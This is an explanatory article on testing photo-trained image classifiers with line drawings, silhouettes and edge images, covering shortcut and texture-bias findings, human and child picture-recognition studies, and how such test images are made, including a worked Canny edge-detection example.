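# Testing vision models on line drawings, silhouettes and edge images: how the tests are built and what accuracy gaps show

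## What does a line-drawing test measure?

A line-drawing test examines an image classifier, a program that names the category of the object in a picture, such as "dog" or "chair". The classifier has usually learned its categories from photographs. A researcher shows it drawings, silhouettes or software-traced outlines of the same kinds of object and counts how many it names correctly. People recognize such pictures easily, but many classifiers that do well on photographs have failed on them. Vision scientists have taken these failures as evidence about what the classifiers had learned from the photographs.

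Vision models no longer usually fail these tests. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 filled silhouettes, and 34 were more accurate than the human observers. Only four of those 34 made mistakes that matched people's as closely as people's mistakes match one another's. A high score therefore needs as much interpretation as a low one, and the interpretation depends on how the classifier gets its categories.

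### How a classifier learns from photographs

Current classifiers are mostly deep neural networks. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, describe such a network as a very large collection of simple units joined by connections of variable strength, called weights. During training, the network receives a photograph and produces a probability for each category. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the photograph's label and adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the correct category. After many passes through a large collection of photographs, the network names most of them correctly. Nobody specifies what in the picture it should respond to.

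For most work on line drawings, that large collection is ImageNet, or more exactly the part of it used in a yearly competition from 2010. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014) collected photographs of 1,000 categories from Flickr and other search engines, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check that each one contained the right object. Since 2012 the set has held 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The labels are good: the team checked 1,500 test photographs by hand and found five errors. The categories are narrow, and 120 of them are breeds of dog. In 2012 a network called AlexNet cut the competition's error rate from 25.8% to 16.4%, counting an answer as correct if the true category was among the network's five best guesses. Wichmann and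 Geirhos put the error rate of the best later systems below 1%.

Two kinds of network appear throughout this literature. One is the convolutional network, which passes small filters across the image, so its early layers respond to local patterns and its later layers combine them over increasingly large areas. Examples include AlexNet and the ResNets, which were the leading family from 2015 to 2020.

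*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presented the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and relates every patch to every other through self-attention. A convolutional network has the importance of neighbouring pixels built into each layer, but a vision transformer starts with almost no such assumption and has to learn from data how the patches are positioned relative to one another.

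### Why a high score on photographs leaves the cue open

Researchers usually test a classifier on held-out photographs, which the network did not see in training. They split one collection at random into training and test sets, so the two sets have the same statistics. This test can detect a network that has only memorised its training pictures. It cannot distinguish between two networks that reach the right answer by different methods if both methods work in that collection.

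In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this problem: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position. All three also work on new images built the same way, so a high score on those images doesn't show which rule the network learned. When the researchers put the stars and moons in other positions, accuracy fell to chance, which showed that the network had learned to go by position. They call such a rule a shortcut, meaning that it works on held-out data but fails when the data change in a way that should not matter. Their network was not convolutional, and they note that a convolutional design would have prevented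 this particular shortcut.

A cue is any property of an image that helps to identify the object, and a photograph of an elephant offers several. Its wrinkled grey skin is a texture, meaning a surface pattern whose statistics are the same across a region, as with fur or brick. The curve at the tip of the trunk is local shape, the form of a short stretch of contour. The arrangement of trunk, ears, body and legs is global shape. Colour and the savannah background are also cues, and all of these tend to occur together. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) argued in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* that success on photographs reveals little about which cue a network uses, because texture and shape are often highly correlated in natural images and training does not require the network to use one rather than the other.

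A network can score 70% or 80% on held-out ImageNet photographs without access to global shape, the way an object's parts fit together. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, report scores for BagNets, which are convolutional networks altered so that each unit receives input from only a small patch of the image. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, a BagNet had the true category among its five best guesses for 86.4% of photographs. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to hold the layout of an animal, it did so for 70.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 92.9%. These results do not show that ordinary networks work in the same way as BagNets.

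### Keep the category, remove the cue

A line-drawing test breaks the correlation by removing some of the cues from each picture while keeping its category. The researcher then measures how much accuracy remains. This is a form of out-of-distribution test, in which the test images have different statistics from the training images but the correct categories stay the same. The basic version is also zero-shot, meaning the model isn't trained on the new kind of image beforehand.

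The tests use several kinds of picture, which remove different information. A line drawing is made by a person and follows the object's contours closely. A sketch is also handmade, but simplifies or distorts the contours. An edge image is computed from a photograph by an edge detector, software that draws lines where brightness changes abruptly. All three remove most of the colour and surface texture but can keep contours inside the object, such as the line of a jaw or the spokes of a wheel. A silhouette fills the object with a single tone, so only the outer boundary remains.

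The result is an accuracy gap, a term with two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean the difference between one observer's accuracy on photographs and on drawings, whether that observer is a person or a model, or the difference between people's accuracy and a model's on the same drawings. If the drawings are hard for everybody, a model can show a wide gap of the first kind and none of the second.

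In the shortcut paper, Geirhos and colleagues set three conditions for a useful test: the image statistics must clearly shift, there must be a well-defined right answer (white noise has none for a network trained on photographs), and most current models must struggle. Drawings easily meet the first two. Whether models still struggle depends on the date and the pictures, as the 2026 silhouette scores show. Researchers still use the older picture sets. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), for example, uses a suite of 17 out-of-distribution sets from 2021, including sketches, edge images and silhouettes, to measure how far models generalise in a human-like way.

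An invented example shows the inference in its simplest form. Suppose that three classifiers sort pictures into 16 equally sized categories, and that each classifies 95% of held-out photographs correctly. One uses only texture, one uses only shape, and the third uses both. The third can classify 60 of every 100 photographs correctly from shape alone, but needs texture as well for the other 40. All three are then tested on drawings that keep all of the shape and none of the texture, and they guess when they lack the information they need. A guess is right 6.25% of the time. The shape classifier still scores 95%, while the texture classifier guesses on every drawing and averages 6.25%. The mixed classifier gets 60 of every 100 drawings right from shape and an average of 2.5 more by guessing at the other 40, for an accuracy of 62.5%.

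| Invented classifier | Photographs | Drawings | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture only | 95% | 6.25% | 88.75 |
| Shape only | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Texture and shape | 95% | 62.5% | 32.5 |

Three systems that scored about the same on held-out photographs now score very differently. Assuming that a network guesses evenly across categories is a simplification, though a fairly harmless one. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) found that networks do not spread their answers evenly when the signal gets weak. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" to almost every image. If each category has the same number of pictures, a network that always answers "bottle" is right 6.25% of the time, the same as one that guesses evenly.

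### Four explanations of a drop

The example works because we know the cue and the drawings are perfect. A real evaluator has only the scores, such as 95% on photographs and 62.5% on drawings. The mixed classifier would produce those scores, but so would several quite different systems.

The test is appealing because a drop in accuracy can be read as a sign that the model relied on the removed cue. In the texture paper, Geirhos and colleagues made greyscale, silhouette and edge versions of 160 colour pictures of objects on a white background. People and four ImageNet-trained networks scored almost perfectly on the colour originals and equally well on the greyscale versions. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was even larger on edge images. The gap therefore appeared when texture was removed, not when colour was, as one would expect if the networks depended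 on texture.

The same team also offered a rival explanation, that accuracy might drop because the image statistics are unfamiliar. A network that has seen only photographs may respond erratically to thin black lines on white, whatever cue it normally uses. In the noise experiments of Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, a network trained on images with salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels) did no better than chance on images with uniform noise (a random change to every pixel), even though the two look much alike to people and the objects' shapes were still in the pictures. Unfamiliar image statistics could also explain a drop on edge images.

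The network may also represent shape without using it in its final layers. A representation is the pattern of activity that an image evokes in a layer of the network, and the final layers turn that pattern into a category. If texture was enough to name nearly every training photograph, those layers may have learned to rely on texture, leaving shape information in earlier layers unused. Baker and colleagues call this "the latency problem". Poor accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network's representation lacks shape information.

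Finally, the picture itself may have lost information that no observer can recover. An oven filled in with black becomes a near-rectangle that could be many things, and an edge detector run on a furry animal may hide its contour among short strokes. Researchers test people on a set of pictures to find out how much information it still contains. In 2021 Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, collected 85,120 responses from 90 observers for the suite of 17 sets, because one can no longer assume near-perfect human accuracy on images this far from ordinary photographs. If people also score 62.5%, the drop from photographs to drawings is poor evidence of a flaw in the model.

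Several of these causes can act at once, and it is impossible to tell from a single accuracy figure how many of the 32.5 points each one accounts for. Much of the research since 2018 has been aimed at making the further measurements needed to separate them.

### Why the cue matters outside the laboratory

Evaluators test models on silhouettes to find out which cues they depend on, since few people need a silhouette classifier for its own sake. The cue matters because a model that depends on something that merely accompanies the object can fail when conditions change, and testing on held-out data will not reveal the problem. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used the hospital's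 pneumonia rate to make its predictions. They also cite networks that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach.

Texture is a less clear-cut case than a metal token. Fur is part of the cat, unlike the grass around a cow, and a classifier that relies on fur will be right about most cats. This reliance becomes a weakness only when the surface is hidden, altered or misleading, and a drawing is an easy way to create that condition.

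## How well do people recognise drawings, and do they have to learn to?

Comparing people with a classifier trained on photographs depends on two claims: that people recognise drawings about as well as photographs, and that they can do so without having learned to, which would make the test zero-shot for them as it is for the model. Psychologists tested both claims long before anyone tested deep networks on drawings, and the evidence for the first is much stronger.

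### Speed and errors in adults

The standard reference on how well people recognise drawings is Biederman and Ju's *Surface versus Edge-Based Determinants of Visual Recognition* (1988). Biederman had already reported its main results in *Recognition-by-Components* (1987). People saw slides of common objects for 50 to 100 milliseconds. Each object was shown both as a professional colour photograph and as a simplified line drawing of its main parts. In three experiments people named the object, and in a fourth they said whether it matched a name they had been given. Overall, people responded 11 milliseconds sooner to the photographs, but with an error rate 3.9% higher. Since one difference favours photographs and the other favours drawings, Biederman treats performance on the two as equivalent.

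The experiments also found that colour photographs helped no more with objects whose colour is a clue to what they are, such as bananas, than with objects that can be any colour, such as chairs. This was true even in the matching task, where people knew in advance which colour to expect.

Adults can also recognise objects from drawings with many parts missing. In another experiment Biederman describes, 48 people named line drawings of 36 objects after a single exposure of 100 milliseconds, followed by a mask of jumbled lines. They made almost no errors on complete drawings. For objects that needed six or nine parts to look complete, such as an elephant or an airplane, they were still almost 90% accurate when the drawing had only three or four parts.

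These results hold for clear drawings of ordinary objects. Biederman expected photographs to be easier to recognise than drawings where edges have low contrast, and thought that people identify materials such as sand or water mainly by their surface. His laboratory also found that highly stylised or unusual examples of a category were extremely hard to identify in a brief exposure. *Effect of surface characteristics and style of production on naming and verification* reports that line width, exposure and contrast all affected how long people took to name a drawing.

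The result is much the same without time pressure. In *From photos to sketches*, Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022) asked 480 people online to type a one-word label for pictures of 42 kinds of object. Each person saw only photographs, only line drawings or only sketches, so nobody could carry an answer over from a photograph to a drawing. Accuracy was nearly identical for photographs and line drawings, and slightly lower for sketches, which distorted the contours.

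### A boy who had no lessons in pictures

All these adults had presumably seen thousands of drawings. Testing whether that experience is necessary requires someone who knows the objects but hasn't learned about pictures, and such people are hard to find. Hochberg and Brooks (1962), in *Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability*, reported on a boy whose parents had tried to keep him from learning about pictures.

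From birth, the boy learned his words from toys and other solid objects. Almost all of these were plain or coloured by part, as a doll's face and dress are, rather than decorated with pictures of objects. His parents kept pictures away from him as far as they could and never named one in his hearing, but he still saw some. A Japanese print hung in a room he often passed through, and there were billboards along the roads. Six times he came across a picture book or saw a baby-food label. A spinning top had elves on it, so he could play with it only under supervision, and his high chair had a decal of babies.

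By 19 months the boy was looking for pictures himself. He glimpsed a horse on a television in the next room and cried "dog", and he pointed at the decal on his chair and said "baby". His parents could not have ignored such remarks for much longer, so testing began.

He saw 21 pictures, one at a time, on small cards. With one exception, he saw the outline drawing of each object before any photograph of it, so he could not recognise the photograph first and transfer the name to the drawing. The researchers taped what he said. For the next month he could look at picture books but still had no television, and nobody responded when he named a picture. He then took a second test with new pictures.

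Hochberg and Brooks used two judges who had not been at the tests, because a toddler's speech is hard to make out and a parent who knows that the card shows a shoe may hear "shoe". The judges first listened to the boy naming the real objects, to get used to his pronunciation. They then heard the test recordings and worked out from his words alone which object each card showed. For the first test they chose from a list of eight names, any of which could occur more than once. The words they made out included "car", "shoe", "dolly" and "key". If only the line drawings that both judges identified correctly are counted, the probability of matching that many by chance was well under 1 in 100.

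The recordings were messy. Some of the boy's "shoe" answers may have been "thank you" for the card, and on one trial he named his sister because she had just walked into the room. Even so, one child who recognised drawings without any teaching is enough to refute the view that a line drawing is an arbitrary code whose meaning has to be taught. Hochberg and Brooks concluded that people have an unlearned tendency to respond to lines on paper as they have learned to respond to the edges of surfaces.

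A study of one child can't show how common the ability is, or how good. It also doesn't show that someone who had never seen a picture would succeed, because the boy had some exposure to pictures, though no instruction. Hochberg and Brooks conceded that a child with no exposure might fail, but thought it improbable.

Later papers have tended to drop this distinction. *Can Deep Neural Networks Rival Human Ability to Generalize* (Kubilius, Kar and colleagues, 2018) cites the study for recognition of line drawings "even in the absence of prior experience". *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026), a toolbox for testing networks on psychological findings, states that people easily identify line drawings the first time they see them, which is more than this one boy's results can show.

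### Adults with little experience of pictures

Adults from communities with few pictures would be better subjects than a toddler, because they know their objects thoroughly, have mature vision and can say what they see. Hochberg and Brooks began from anecdotes about such people failing to identify pictured objects. The best-known argument for learning also comes from research on such people. In *Pictorial Perception and Culture*, Deregowski (1972) drew on experiments in Africa to conclude that people of different cultures perceive pictures differently and that picture perception requires some form of learning.

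Whether people have to learn to perceive pictures depends largely on whether "perceiving" means naming the objects or judging their depth. The only formal study that Hochberg and Brooks could find, published by W. Hudson in 1960, was about depth. Hudson's cards showed a hunter, an antelope and an elephant, with cues such as size and overlap to indicate which animal was farther away. A viewer can name all three and still misjudge the distances. Learning to judge depth from such cues is different from learning to recognise an elephant in outline, and line-drawing tests for classifiers measure only recognition.

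The results for naming are more favourable. Kennedy and Ross (1975), in *Outline Picture Perception by the Songe of Papua*, showed outline drawings to people in Papua New Guinea who had little experience of pictures, and found that they could identify familiar objects. Kennedy (1974), in *A Psychology of Picture Perception*, also points to careful work by Nadel in 1937, in which Nigerian peoples with very different cultures had little difficulty with photographs. Kennedy is sceptical about some of the reported failures. For instance, some of Deregowski's subjects believed that their chances of a job depended on the test.

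Successes deserve more weight than failures here. A person may fail because the drawing is poor, the object is unfamiliar, the question is odd or the tester is intimidating, but is much less likely to name drawn objects correctly time after time without recognising them. Still, these successes don't come from timed comparisons of matched photographs and drawings like Biederman and Ju's, and people with "little experience" of pictures have again had some.

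### Preschool children

Young children are easier to recruit, and they have had less time to learn about pictures. Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024), in *Fast and robust visual recognition young children*, tested 128 children between 3 and 5 years old on object outlines. Some children saw complete outlines, others saw outlines with perturbed contours, and the rest saw outlines with parts deleted. Each outline appeared for 100 to 300 milliseconds, with a masking pattern before and after it to limit visual processing time. The child then chose between two answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

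The 4- and 5-year-olds beat chance with every kind of outline at every duration. The 3-year-olds beat chance at every duration with complete outlines, but only at 200 milliseconds with perturbed outlines and only at 250 milliseconds with outlines that had parts missing. The full study by Ayzenberg and colleagues (2025), *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children*, also reports success at 100 milliseconds from the age of 3. According to Temple University (2025), where Ayzenberg works, the only computer models that outperformed the children had more visual experience than any human could have.

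This is impressive for a 3-year-old, but scoring above chance with two options is easier than naming the picture. A child may be able to tell an airplane from a car by one long wing without being able to say what the picture shows. Preschoolers have also usually had several years of picture books, so the study is better evidence that recognition from outlines is fast and early than that it is unlearned.

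In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 on distorted photographs, to see whether adults cope with distortion only because they have seen so much of it. The 4- to 6-year-olds were already remarkably robust, which is evidence against the idea that robustness builds up slowly with experience. This may not hold for line drawings, which young children have probably seen far more often than photographs covered in artificial noise.

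*Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* reviews work showing that recognition under clutter, noise or abstraction does not become adult-like until at least age 10. In *Parallel developmental changes in children's production and recognition of line drawings* (2024), older children recognised drawings better than younger ones and made better use of the informative detail in them. The difference in use of detail held among children who made no mistakes when matching photographs, so lapses of attention are unlikely to explain it. Older children have both more mature brains and more practice with pictures, and comparing age groups can't separate the effects of the two.

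Evidence also suggests that the youngest children recognise objects differently. Pereira and Smith found that toddlers who could say fewer object names relied on individual features and parts, while those who could say more used overall shape. When the boy in Hochberg and Brooks's study said "car" when shown a drawing, he may have been responding to its wheels. That would still be recognition from lines, but weaker evidence that he saw the whole form.

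### Why lines might be enough

If people need little or no teaching, something about ordinary vision must make lines work. Real objects don't have black lines around them, but their edges usually appear in the eye's image as a change from lighter to darker. Many cells in the early visual areas of the brain respond to such a change at a particular place and angle, and they also respond to a thin line there. In *What Line Drawings Reveal About the Visual Brain*, Sayim and Cavanagh (2011) argue that line drawings work because a drawn contour produces much the same signal as the real edge would, which the rest of the visual system then processes as usual.

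Biederman proposes that the visual system first extracts an object's edges, in effect making a line drawing of it. It then splits this drawing at deep concavities, such as where a cup's handle meets its side, and matches the pieces to a set of about 36 simple volumes, such as cylinders, blocks and cones, which he calls geons. If so, a line drawing would lose almost nothing needed for recognition. Biederman and Ju's results fit the edge-based part of this theory well. Their experiments didn't test the particular list of volumes, and Biederman acknowledges that no experiment had.

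Biederman's experiments on damaged drawings suggest that exciting edge cells cannot fully explain how people recognise drawings. He erased parts of the contour in drawings of 35 objects to make two versions of each. In the first, viewers could fill in the gaps by continuing a line or curve. In the second, the gaps fell at the concavities, so continuing the lines joined up the wrong parts. People named the first version accurately if they had long enough to look, though at 100 milliseconds they made errors on 65% of the drawings. On the second version the median error rate was 100%, and for most of the objects even five seconds of viewing did not help. Both versions were missing an equivalent amount of contour, so the difference came from whether viewers could work out the parts from the remaining lines.

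Another problem for the edge account is that the eye's image contains many edges that artists normally leave out, including the borders of shadows. Cells that respond to a change in brightness would respond to these too. Hertzmann (2020), in *Why Do Line Drawings Work?*, proposes instead that the visual system treats a drawing as an approximately realistic picture of a scene. If a matt white vase is lit by a lamp right beside the viewer's head, the parts facing the viewer are bright and the surface darkens as it curves away, leaving a thin dark band along the outline. With the contrast increased, the result looks like a line drawing. On this view, people can see the vase in the drawing because they can already interpret unusual materials and lighting in the real world.

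Both accounts allow people to recognise drawings without any training with pictures, so seeing someone recognise a drawing at first sight doesn't favour either one. Failures to recognise a related kind of picture, the two-tone image, are more informative. A two-tone image is a photograph converted to pure black and white, so that shadows and dark surfaces merge into the same black patches. Adults who have seen the original photograph usually recognise the two-tone version at once. Yoon, Witthoft and Winawer (2007) found that preschool children generally can't, even with the photograph next to it. When the researchers asked them to mark matching parts in both pictures, the children often marked the right place on the photograph and a nonsensical one on the two-tone image, although they did the task well with two identical photographs.

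A two-tone image is closer to a photograph than a line drawing is, because software can make one from a photograph simply by raising the contrast. Preschoolers nevertheless find two-tone images much harder to recognise than line drawings. A good line drawing shows the boundaries of the object and leaves out those of the shadows, whereas a two-tone image mixes the two. The children's difficulty fits Hertzmann's account if the imagined lighting is the kind that makes outlines dark, but it is evidence against the claim that young children can make sense of a scene under any lighting. It also shows that ease of recognition depends on which contours a picture keeps, and in a line drawing the artist chooses them.

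### Photographs and drawings in the brain

If people recognise drawings through ordinary visual processes, the brain should handle them in much the same way as photographs. Alternatively, the brain may need to process a drawing further before matching it to the object. Johannes Singer, who led the labelling study, tested this with another team using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which shows where brain activity changes, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which tracks it millisecond by millisecond. Neuroscience News' *The Power of Lines and Strokes* summarises the work. Participants saw objects such as dogs and cars as photographs, detailed line drawings and quick sketches.

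The team trained a statistical classifier to identify the category of object a person was looking at from their pattern of brain activity. This worked about as early for drawings and sketches as for photographs, and in overlapping brain regions. When trained on responses to one kind of picture and tested on responses to another, the classifier generalised strongly from early stages of processing onwards. This means that a drawing of a dog evokes a pattern like the one a photograph of a dog evokes. If drawings had needed an additional round of processing, the similarity should have appeared late.

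The match was incomplete, as the effects were smaller for more abstract pictures and photographs produced a stronger representation overall. The recordings also can't show whether the similarity was learned. Participants who have looked at drawings since childhood might have learned to process them this quickly, and their brain activity would look the same if they hadn't needed to learn.

### Experience of objects and experience of pictures

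Researchers can control what animals see in ways that would be unethical with children. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* describes newborn chicks raised in chambers where the only objects they saw either had normal surfaces or were line drawings. The chicks raised with normal surfaces learned to recognise their object from new viewpoints, while those raised with line drawings still performed at chance after more than 100 hours of looking at the drawings.

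Transfer in the other direction seems to be easier. Parron and Washburn, in *Contrasting the Edge- and Surface-Based Theories of Object Recognition*, trained five macaques to tell four simple volumes apart and then tested them on line drawings and silhouettes of the same volumes. The monkeys scored above chance on both, and about equally well. The volumes were much simpler than a dog or a teapot, but monkeys have no drawing conventions to learn. Together with the results from Hochberg and Brooks's boy, these results make it plausible that the ability to recognise drawings comes mostly from experience with objects and that experience with pictures adds to it.

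People who are compared with a classifier have nearly always seen drawings before. Kubilius and colleagues noted that their observers were familiar with cartoons and similar styles but their networks were not, and people tended to do better than the networks on those styles. On images that were unfamiliar to both, such as photographs cut into shuffled blocks, the networks generally did about as well as people. Familiarity could explain this pattern, but so could people's reliance on object shape, which shuffling destroys.

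It is well established that adults name clear line drawings about as fast and as accurately as photographs. From one carefully raised toddler, a few studies of adults with little exposure to pictures, and some animal experiments, it is reasonable to infer that they could do so without ever having seen a picture. A network trained only on photographs may fail on drawings that adults find easy, but the adults have had years of practice with drawings that the network has not.

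## How are the test images made?

Many tests of networks use edge-detecting software instead of an artist, because it can convert any number of photographs and puts each line exactly where the edge was. The software can't distinguish an object's outline from its fur or shadow, so it draws them all, and its pictures can be harder to read than an artist's.

Most methods of making test images also add something that was not in the photograph, such as stray strokes or large areas of solid black. Readers need to know how the researchers made an image to judge whether a network failed because of what was removed or what was added.

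### From photograph to edge image

Geirhos and colleagues used 160 photographs in the texture paper, ten for each of 16 categories. They found most of them through Google image search by adding "white background" to the name of the object. When that did not turn up enough pictures, they took photographs from ImageNet and made the background white by hand. They made the edge images with a single line of MATLAB code that converted each photograph to greyscale, blurred it, ran the Canny edge detector and inverted the result, so the lines came out black on white.

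The Canny edge detector smooths the image, measures the brightness gradient, thins the edges, and applies two thresholds. A row of 14 pixels from an invented photograph of a dark dog illustrates these steps. Brightness runs from 0 for black to 255 for white. From left to right, the row crosses a pale floor (200), the dog's shadow on the floor (160), its coat (40), a pale tuft of hair two pixels wide (120), and the coat again.

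Smoothing replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, so that random specks do not turn into edges. In this example, the pixel counts twice and each neighbour once. The sixth pixel, the last one in the shadow, becomes (160 + 2 × 160 + 40) ÷ 4 = 130. A real detector also takes a weighted average, but over a wider, two-dimensional area.

The gradient is how steeply brightness changes. Within a single row, it is the difference between one smoothed pixel and the next. In a full image, the detector combines the horizontal and vertical differences to get the size and direction of the change.

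Smoothing has spread each boundary over several pixels, so the detector has to thin it. The boundary between the shadow and the dog now shows up as differences of 30, 60 and 30. The detector keeps only the largest, which turns the blurred band into a thin line.

| Pixel | Brightness | After smoothing | Difference from next pixel | After thinning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (floor) | 200 | 200 | 0 | |
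| 2 (floor) | 200 | 200 | 10 | |
| 3 (floor) | 200 | 190 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 (shadow) | 160 | 170 | 10 | |
| 5 (shadow) | 160 | 160 | 30 | |
| 6 (shadow) | 160 | 130 | 60 | 60 |
| 7 (coat) | 40 | 70 | 30 | |
| 8 (coat) | 40 | 40 | 20 | |
| 9 (coat) | 40 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 (tuft) | 120 | 100 | 0 | |
| 11 (tuft) | 120 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| 12 (coat) | 40 | 60 | 20 | |
| 13 (coat) | 40 | 40 | 0 | |
| 14 (coat) | 40 | 40 | | |

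Four possible lines remain: the edge of the shadow (strength 20), the outline of the dog (60) and the two sides of the tuft (40 each). The detector keeps every line above the higher threshold and discards every line below the lower one. It keeps a line between the two thresholds only if it joins a line above the higher one. This preserves faint parts of a real contour, which usually connect to stronger parts, and removes isolated noise.

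With thresholds of 25 and 50, the detector would keep the dog's outline and remove the shadow. It would also keep the sides of the tuft if they join the outline, as they do for any tuft that reaches the edge of the body. An artist might suggest a shaggy coat with a few pen strokes, but the detector can put two lines around each of the coat's hundreds of tufts. Smoothing removes the finest hairs. If the pale hair were only one pixel wide, the largest difference would be 20, below the lower threshold. More smoothing would remove more of the fur, but it would also round off corners and merge lines that are close together, such as the spokes of a bicycle wheel.

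Better thresholds can't fully solve the problem. If the pale tuft lies at the edge of the dog, against the shadow, the outline there is a step from 160 to 120, the same size as the step from the floor to the shadow, 200 to 160. Any threshold that removes the shadow's edge also removes this part of the dog's outline. The linking rule may restore that part, but it can also restore the shadow's edge, which usually meets the outline at the animal's feet. An artist can leave out the shadow because she knows which edge belongs to the dog.

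Geirhos and colleagues used a blur with a standard deviation of two pixels, left the thresholds at MATLAB's defaults and did not edit the results. The white backgrounds prevented lines from scenery, but fur, reflections and lettering on the object could still produce lines. Geirhos and colleagues describe their silhouettes and edge images as having little to no texture information. That is about right for an edge image of a knife, but in one of a bear, part of the coat may survive as a dense pattern of short strokes. This pattern is also a texture, though not one found in photographs of bears.

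Other detectors learn which edges to keep from photographs in which people have marked the boundaries. *The Im4Sketch Dataset* (Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum) provides edge versions of existing photograph collections made with three of these detectors, BDCN, HED and Structured Forests, and stores the three results as the colour channels of one file. Learned detectors tend to leave out more of the fur and shadow because the people who marked the boundaries left them out. But the test picture then depends on what another trained system treats as a boundary, which is harder to describe than a method with four steps and two thresholds.

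### Silhouettes

To make a silhouette, a researcher first has to separate the object from its background. Geirhos and colleagues did this with the same photographs, using a program called potrace that turns the dark regions of a black-and-white picture into outlines. Because such software separates dark from light rather than object from background, a light part of an object, such as the white face of a clock, can come out as a hole.

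The team checked every silhouette by eye and corrected it in an image editor where necessary. They give the examples of a car wheel, which should be all black, and a doughnut, whose hole should stay white. A person has to decide such cases because the pixels alone don't show that a wheel is solid enough to fill in or that you can see through the hole in a doughnut.

The finished silhouette has no colour, texture or shadows, and none of the stray strokes of an edge image. It also lacks the contours inside the object, which matters more for some objects than for others. An airplane, a chair or a knife usually has a distinctive outline, but a clock becomes a disc, and a keyboard becomes a rectangle that differs from an oven mainly in its proportions. Viewpoint also matters. The outline of a dog seen from the side includes a muzzle, four legs and a tail, but most of these can vanish if the dog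 faces the camera.

How ambiguous a silhouette is also depends on which answers are allowed. A black disc could be a plate, a coin or a ball, but an observer who must choose among this test's 16 categories will probably answer "clock". The same picture would be much harder to identify in a test where people can type any name.

Edge images keep more of the shape than silhouettes do, but the networks in the texture paper did worse on them, possibly because a silhouette adds only a large area of uniform black, while an edge image replaces the object's whole surface with thin lines and scattered strokes. Comparing the two sets therefore does not show how much inner contours help on their own.

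### Drawings by a commissioned artist

An artist drawing an animal can leave out the fur and shadow but keep the jaw. However, artists differ in style and choose their own poses and viewpoints. Singer and colleagues limited these differences by having a professional artist make a drawing and a sketch of each object they had a photograph of. The set covers 42 kinds of object, half natural and half human-made, with three images of each, for a total of 126.

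The photographs show each object cut out from its background. The line drawings differ greatly from the photographs in colour and texture but have nearly the same contours. The sketches have less detail, and the artist also bent the contours and changed the size of some features. This makes three levels of abstraction. Because the sketches change shape as well as detail, an observer who relies entirely on exact shape could do worse on a sketch just because its ears are too large.

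The team scaled all three kinds of picture in the same way and placed them on a grey square of 224 by 224 pixels for the network. The pictures of one object therefore differ mainly in style, which makes the set well suited to measuring the drop in accuracy from photographs to drawings. However, the set is small, with only one picture per object in each style, so each picture accounts for 2.4 percentage points of accuracy. The same person also drew all the drawings and sketches.

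### Drawings collected from the web

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, collected the drawings for ImageNet-Sketch from the web, which avoided the expense of commissioning drawings for all 1,000 ImageNet categories. The set has about as many pictures as the ImageNet validation set and the same categories, so any classifier trained on ImageNet can be tested on it without changes.

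According to the project's page, *ImageNet Sketch*, the team searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each category's standard name, and limited the results to black-and-white pictures. They took 100 results per category, then deleted by hand any that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different category. Where fewer than 50 pictures were left, they added flipped and rotated copies to reach 50.

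The search results had to be cleaned by hand because a search engine matches words. ImageNet has two categories called "crane", a bird and a machine, and a search for "sketch of crane" can return either. The 120 dog breeds are even harder to sort, because a sketch often leaves out the coat that distinguishes one breed from another. With 100,000 search results to clean, some wrong labels probably survived, and a network that correctly names a mislabelled drawing is marked wrong.

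The flipped and rotated copies also weaken the set, because a network that fails on a drawing will probably fail on its mirror image too. If cleaning left 30 usable drawings for a category of 50 images, the other 20 would be copies, and the network's 50 answers would provide less evidence than answers to 50 different drawings. Rotation adds a second change, since a tilted animal may be harder to recognise even in a photograph.

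Sources disagree on how many pictures ImageNet-Sketch contains. The project page gives 50,000, with 50 per category, but TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library that distributes the set, lists 50,889. Singer and colleagues, who used the set to train a network on drawings, report about 51,000, which fits the larger number. The difference is less than 2%, too small to change any conclusion about a large accuracy gap, but if the larger number is right, some categories have more than 50 pictures.

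A more serious problem is that "sketch" covers many styles. The black-and-white filter excludes colour but not grey shading, so the dataset can include both a detailed pencil drawing of a cat and a five-line cartoon of one. A network may recognise the pencil drawing partly by the texture of the fur. ImageNet-Sketch is therefore a poor test of whether a model can recognise shape without texture, though it is a good test of whether a model can handle the varied drawings that people put on the web. Models trained on web images may also have had some of these drawings in their training data.

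ImageNet-Sketch has no matching photograph for each drawing. The drop in a network's score from ImageNet photographs to ImageNet-Sketch therefore reflects differences in pose, viewpoint and background as well as the loss of colour and texture. For example, an ImageNet photograph of a boat usually includes water, while a sketch may show only the boat.

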